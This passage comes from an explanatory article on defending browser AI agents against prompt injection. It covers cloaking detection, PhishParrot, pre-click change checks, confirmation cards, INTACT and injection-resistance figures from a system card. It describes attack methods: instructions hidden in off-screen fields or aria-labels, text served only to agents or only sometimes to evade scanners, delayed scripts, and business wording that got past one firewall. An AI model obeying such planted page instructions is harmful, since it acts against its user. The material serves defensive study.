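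Ordinary sites hide a lot of text that an agent needs, and a defence that removes hidden text would remove this too. A shop's menu may stay hidden until the pointer reaches the word "Kitchen", so the agent would lose the link to the kettles. A help page may collapse every answer, so an agent checking whether the shop accepts returns after 30 days would get only the question. A search button may show only a magnifying glass and keep the word "Search" in a hidden label for screen readers. Without the label, an agent that reads text would get a button with no name.

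Lan and Kaul intend the Sentinel to allow accessibility labels and text further down the page, while treating text at `left: -9999px` as malicious. But Google's ready-made style for screen reader text puts it at `left: -10000px`, so the rule would also block legitimate pages that use this style. Allowing labels is also risky. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) lists the `aria-label` attribute among the places where an attacker can plant instructions.

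As a compromise, software could withhold the contents of a menu or panel until the agent opens it. The agent would then read what a person would read after the same click, but would need an extra step to do so. The software could still pass on labels for buttons and fields, perhaps limited to a few words.

### Loading one address as several visitors

Defenders can find cloaking more easily by loading a page as a fetcher, as a browser agent and as a person's ordinary browser, then comparing the three texts. This is difficult because pages that don't use cloaking also differ between visits.

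Suppose the kettle shop serves a new marker code, K13-B6QT, only to browser agents. A scanner runs the fetcher and the agent from a data centre in the United States, while its ordinary browser uses a home connection in Britain and has cookies from an earlier visit.

| Passage | Fetcher | Agent | Ordinary browser | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue kettle, 1.7 litres | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
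| Loading reviews | Yes | No | No | A script replaces it |
| $52, ships from Ohio | Yes | Yes | No | Regional version |
| £39, ships from Leeds | No | No | Yes | Regional version |
| Advertisement for a toaster | No | Yes | No | Rotating advertisement |
| Welcome back, Sam | No | No | Yes | Personalisation |
| K13-B6QT | No | Yes | No | Cloaking |

The fetcher or the agent received four passages that the ordinary browser didn't, and only one of them was planted. The scanner can avoid the regional difference by making every visit from the same country, and the greeting by starting each visit without cookies. It can recognise the loading message by checking whether the page's script removes it, but it shouldn't simply ignore such text, as code 2 showed.

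Repeated visits help with advertisements. Let *q* be the probability that a rotating advertisement appears on any one visit. If the scanner makes *n* visits as an agent and *n* as an ordinary browser, the probability that the advertisement appears in all the agent visits and none of the others is

*qⁿ*(1 − *q*)*ⁿ* ≤ 1/4*ⁿ*.

With one visit of each kind, the chance that an advertisement shown on only some visits causes a false alarm can be as high as 25%. The chance is at most 1.6% with three visits of each kind and at most 0.1% with five. If a page has ten such advertisements, each appearing half the time, three visits of each kind would produce about 156 false alarms per 1,000 pages, and five would produce about 10.

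The calculation assumes that the advertisements don't depend on who is visiting. A bot check such as "Confirm that you are human" may appear every time an agent visits but never for an ordinary visitor, so repeating the visits won't filter it out. A person or a model then has to judge whether the passage is an instruction.

Requiring a passage to appear on every agent visit also lets attackers evade the scanner by serving the passage only occasionally. If the shop served K13-B6QT on one agent visit in ten, the code would appear on all three visits only once in 1,000 scans. A scanner that flagged any passage unique to one agent visit would catch more, but every rotating advertisement would again trigger a false alarm.

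If the site recognises that software controls the scanner's "ordinary" browser, for instance from its pointer movements, it may send the planted text on every visit. The scanner then finds no difference and gives no warning. A user who wants to check one suspicious answer does better to compare the text their own agent received with the page in their own browser. This comparison still misses text that appears only after a click, unless the user and the agent click the same things.

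### A crawler that adapts its disguise

Phishing sites, which imitate real companies to steal passwords, use cloaking in the opposite direction, showing people the fake login page and security crawlers something harmless. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) cites an earlier analysis that found cloaking in 96.5% of 2,933 phishing kits, the ready-made packages that criminals use to build such sites.

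PhishParrot is a crawler that chooses what kind of visitor to pose as for each address. It makes a simple first visit and records the domain's registration, the server's replies and the page's structure. It then searches a database of earlier crawls for similar sites and gives a language model five examples where the crawl reached the phishing page and five where it failed. The model suggests browser headers, a country and a type of network, such as a home or mobile connection, and PhishParrot visits again with those settings.

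Nakano and colleagues tested it on 32,487 suspicious addresses over 21 days in March 2025. They compared it with a headless browser in a US data centre and a browser with an identity chosen at random from 510 combinations. Three phishing detectors judged the pages each crawler retrieved. The table shows the share of addresses the detectors classified correctly.

| Detector | Data-centre browser | Random identity | PhishParrot |
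|---|---|---|---|
| ChatPhishDetector | 58.9% | 64.4% | 92.7% |
| VisualPhishnet | 50.8% | 52.4% | 84.7% |
| StackModel | 54.6% | 54.4% | 86.7% |

Using a random identity hardly helped, probably because a site aimed at phone users in Japan also turns away a desktop user in Brazil. More than half of the identities PhishParrot suggested used home internet connections in Japan. A scanner looking for instructions aimed at agents would likewise need to imitate a particular agent in a particular place.

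Better disguises may not explain the whole improvement. With ChatPhishDetector, the share of harmless sites classified correctly also rose, from 52.4% with the data-centre browser to 89.6%, although harmless sites have no phishing page to uncover. PhishParrot took about six seconds longer per address than the data-centre browser, but it was cheap, with the model costing $0.002.

The method learns from examples, so it would be hard to adapt to AI agents for now. Nakano and colleagues began with 624 successful and 1,223 failed crawls, which three engineers had labelled. No site has been confirmed to serve planted instructions only to agents, so a similar database could contain only researchers' test pages. PhishParrot also doesn't imitate human behaviour, and Nakano and colleagues concede that advanced bot checks may require a person.

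### Pages that change before the agent acts

Jiang and colleagues studied pages that change after an agent looks at them but before it clicks. They tested ten agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. On some pages, an advertisement or pop-up moved to where the agent planned to click. On others, a price or stock level changed, or a one-time password expired. In one case, the user told the agent to buy a ticket for at most $600, and the price rose from $500 when the agent looked to $700 when it clicked.

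Seven agents failed all 14 cases. Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use avoided the moving advertisements and pop-ups because they click on a page element rather than a screen position. They still failed all nine cases in which a value changed or something expired.

Jiang and colleagues propose a check just before each action. When the agent looks at the page, two standard browser tools start recording changes to the DOM and to the sizes of visible elements. If they have recorded anything by the time the agent is ready to act, the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

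The researchers added this check to OpenAI's sample agent and ran each case ten times. The agent went wrong in all 14 cases without the check, even when its prompt warned it to watch for changes, and in none with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step, while the model typically needed 5 to 15 seconds to choose an action. About 0.13 seconds still pass between the check and the click, but an attacker would find it hard to time an attack for that gap because the model's planning time varies.

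False alarms are a bigger practical problem. Even an advertisement far from the button can stop the agent repeatedly if it refreshes every few seconds. The check could also miss some changes, such as a script redrawing a price on a canvas without changing the DOM or the size of any element.

The check protects the agent's clicks but not what it reads, and Jiang and colleagues left prompt injection out of their study. If a script adds an instruction after a delay, as on the scam advertisement, the check cancels the pending click, but the agent then looks at the page again and reads the instruction. A scanner can avoid its own timing gap by inspecting the exact text that the agent's software is about to give the model, rather than a separate copy of the page. The scanner then receives everything the agent does under all four conditions, but it must still recognise an instruction from its wording.

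### Keeping page text away from the planning

Some defences try to stop planted text from changing the agent's plan once the agent has read it. Irshad and colleagues describe two approaches. The simpler is to mark the page's text as untrusted or train the model to prioritise the user's instructions, but Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that marking alone is unreliable.

The other approach gives the untrusted text to a separate model that has no tools. Suppose a user wants to buy the kettle if it costs less than £40. The main model plans the purchase without seeing the page, and the separate model reads the page and returns only the price. An instruction on the page to open the user's email can't add a step to the plan, whether it arrived through a script, a click or cloaking.

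The page can still supply a false price, and the agent would then buy the kettle based on it. The approach is also less suited to tasks such as setting up software from online documentation, where the agent can't plan every step before reading the documentation.

### Limiting permissions and confirming actions

The Guard in the Cognitive Firewall limits what the agent can do, whatever it has read. When Lan and Kaul removed this stage, the share of attacks that got through rose from 0.88% to 39.2%. A rule that allowed only reading would also have stopped Brave's Reddit attack.

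In the two successful attacks designed to get around the Cognitive Firewall, polite business language led the system to treat the task as one allowed to change data. Letting the user choose the permission would prevent this. Strict limits also cause errors, and the full system blocked 1.7% of harmless tasks. The prototype's Guard intercepts two JavaScript functions that send requests, but ordinary links and forms don't use them, so an agent that clicks through pages would need a broader block.

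When a task requires an action such as a payment, the agent can ask the user to approve it first. But if the model writes the question after reading a malicious page, or copies a button's label into it, the attacker can influence what the user approves. For example, a button labelled "View delivery details" might submit a payment.

Irshad and colleagues built a confirmation card that takes its information from the action itself. Before the agent submits a form, the software reads the destination, recipient, amount and any attached file from the form's actual contents. The card shows these details and whether they came from the user's request or from the page. It appears in the browser's own interface, where the page can't alter it, and the default answer is no. After the user approves, the software checks that the action hasn't changed.

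In 24 scenarios with several models, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card and never with it. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks, and the card wrongly blocked none. But a simulated user made the decisions, so the test doesn't measure how often real people would approve a card out of habit. For a false invoice, the card would show the account number and that it came from the page, but the user would still have to notice that the number was wrong.

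### Judging elements by what they can do

Iqbal's INTACT takes the separation further by showing the model one page element at a time. When the model decides whether to click a button, it receives the user's request, that button and a short log of earlier actions, but no text from the rest of the page. Separate software then checks whether the element can do what the model proposes. Text in a plain paragraph therefore can't cause a click on a button elsewhere on the page.

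INTACT also records which company's script created or changed each element, which browsers don't do, and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party. On 1,270 real home pages, INTACT attributed an average of 22.7% of a page's elements to third parties, compared with 10% using standard browser information. Most of the difference came from elements that third-party scripts had written directly into the site's own page.

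Iqbal planted harmful requests on copies of 1,091 of these pages and told the model to follow them, to simulate an agent that an attacker had fully persuaded. For comparison, Iqbal used a conventional planner, which read the whole page at once.

| What the planted text asked for | Tests | Conventional planner complied | Got through INTACT's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click something elsewhere on the page | 545 | 404 | 8 |
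| Type information from the page into the attacker's field | 546 | 393 | 132 |

The last column overstates the danger. In the eight cases, the model tried to click the planted note itself, which does nothing. In the 132 cases, it proposed a step on the attacker's field or button, and the software would have waited for the user's consent. The model never copied the requested information because it had never received that information.

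In one of Iqbal's constructed examples, a payment company's form, embedded in a shop's checkout page, contains an off-screen field for the names of the items in the cart. The conventional planner filled it in. INTACT couldn't, because the model didn't have the names when it reached that field, so INTACT didn't need to detect that the field was off-screen.

This protection makes planning much slower and more expensive. The median task took 83 seconds and cost $0.0045, compared with 2.5 seconds and $0.0021 for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running the model's decisions in parallel would reduce the time to about 12.5 seconds. The model also can't compare information across elements, such as the prices of two kettles. For harmless tasks, a language model that compared the two planners' plans judged only the conventional one suitable in 3.7% of cases. The judging model was uncertain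 about a third of each planner's plans, and Iqbal didn't carry out any of them, so the true loss of suitable plans could be larger.

INTACT assumes that the site's owner is honest, so it does not cover a site that cloaks its own pages. It would also treat a comment stored on Reddit's server as Reddit's own text. Showing the model one element at a time would still prevent that comment from directing a click elsewhere on the page. Iqbal's tests did not include summaries or attacks that span several sites.

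### How often current models resist

A model that ignores planted instructions is protected however they arrive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results from Gray Swan's collection of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which cover coding, using software tools and operating a computer through its screen. The table shows how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once.

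| Model | After 1 attempt | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without protections specific to prompt injection. Anthropic's general safety filters were on and passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, which had little effect on the result.

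Opus 5's rate was 2.0% in its own system card. The later figure comes from a larger set of attacks, so scores from different editions of the test aren't comparable. The average also doesn't show that Fable 5.1's rate was much higher for operating a computer through its screen (4.1% after 15 attempts) than for coding or tools, a difference that matters for browser agents.

The Decoder reported that no browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. By the 3/*n* rule, this is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, if the scenarios are typical of what agents meet. In the September tests, Anthropic generated browser attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models. It reports that these attacks still succeed against newer models without additional safeguards. Attacks tailored to the newer models might succeed more often.

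A coding test in the same system card suggests how much it can matter to tailor an attack to its target. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. It succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and 27 against Opus 5. Those numbers fell to 18 and 11 when Anthropic turned on software that checks incoming text for injected instructions. Most attackers can't practise on their target's exact task or try it 200 times, but the owner of a busy website can try different wording on each agent that visits.
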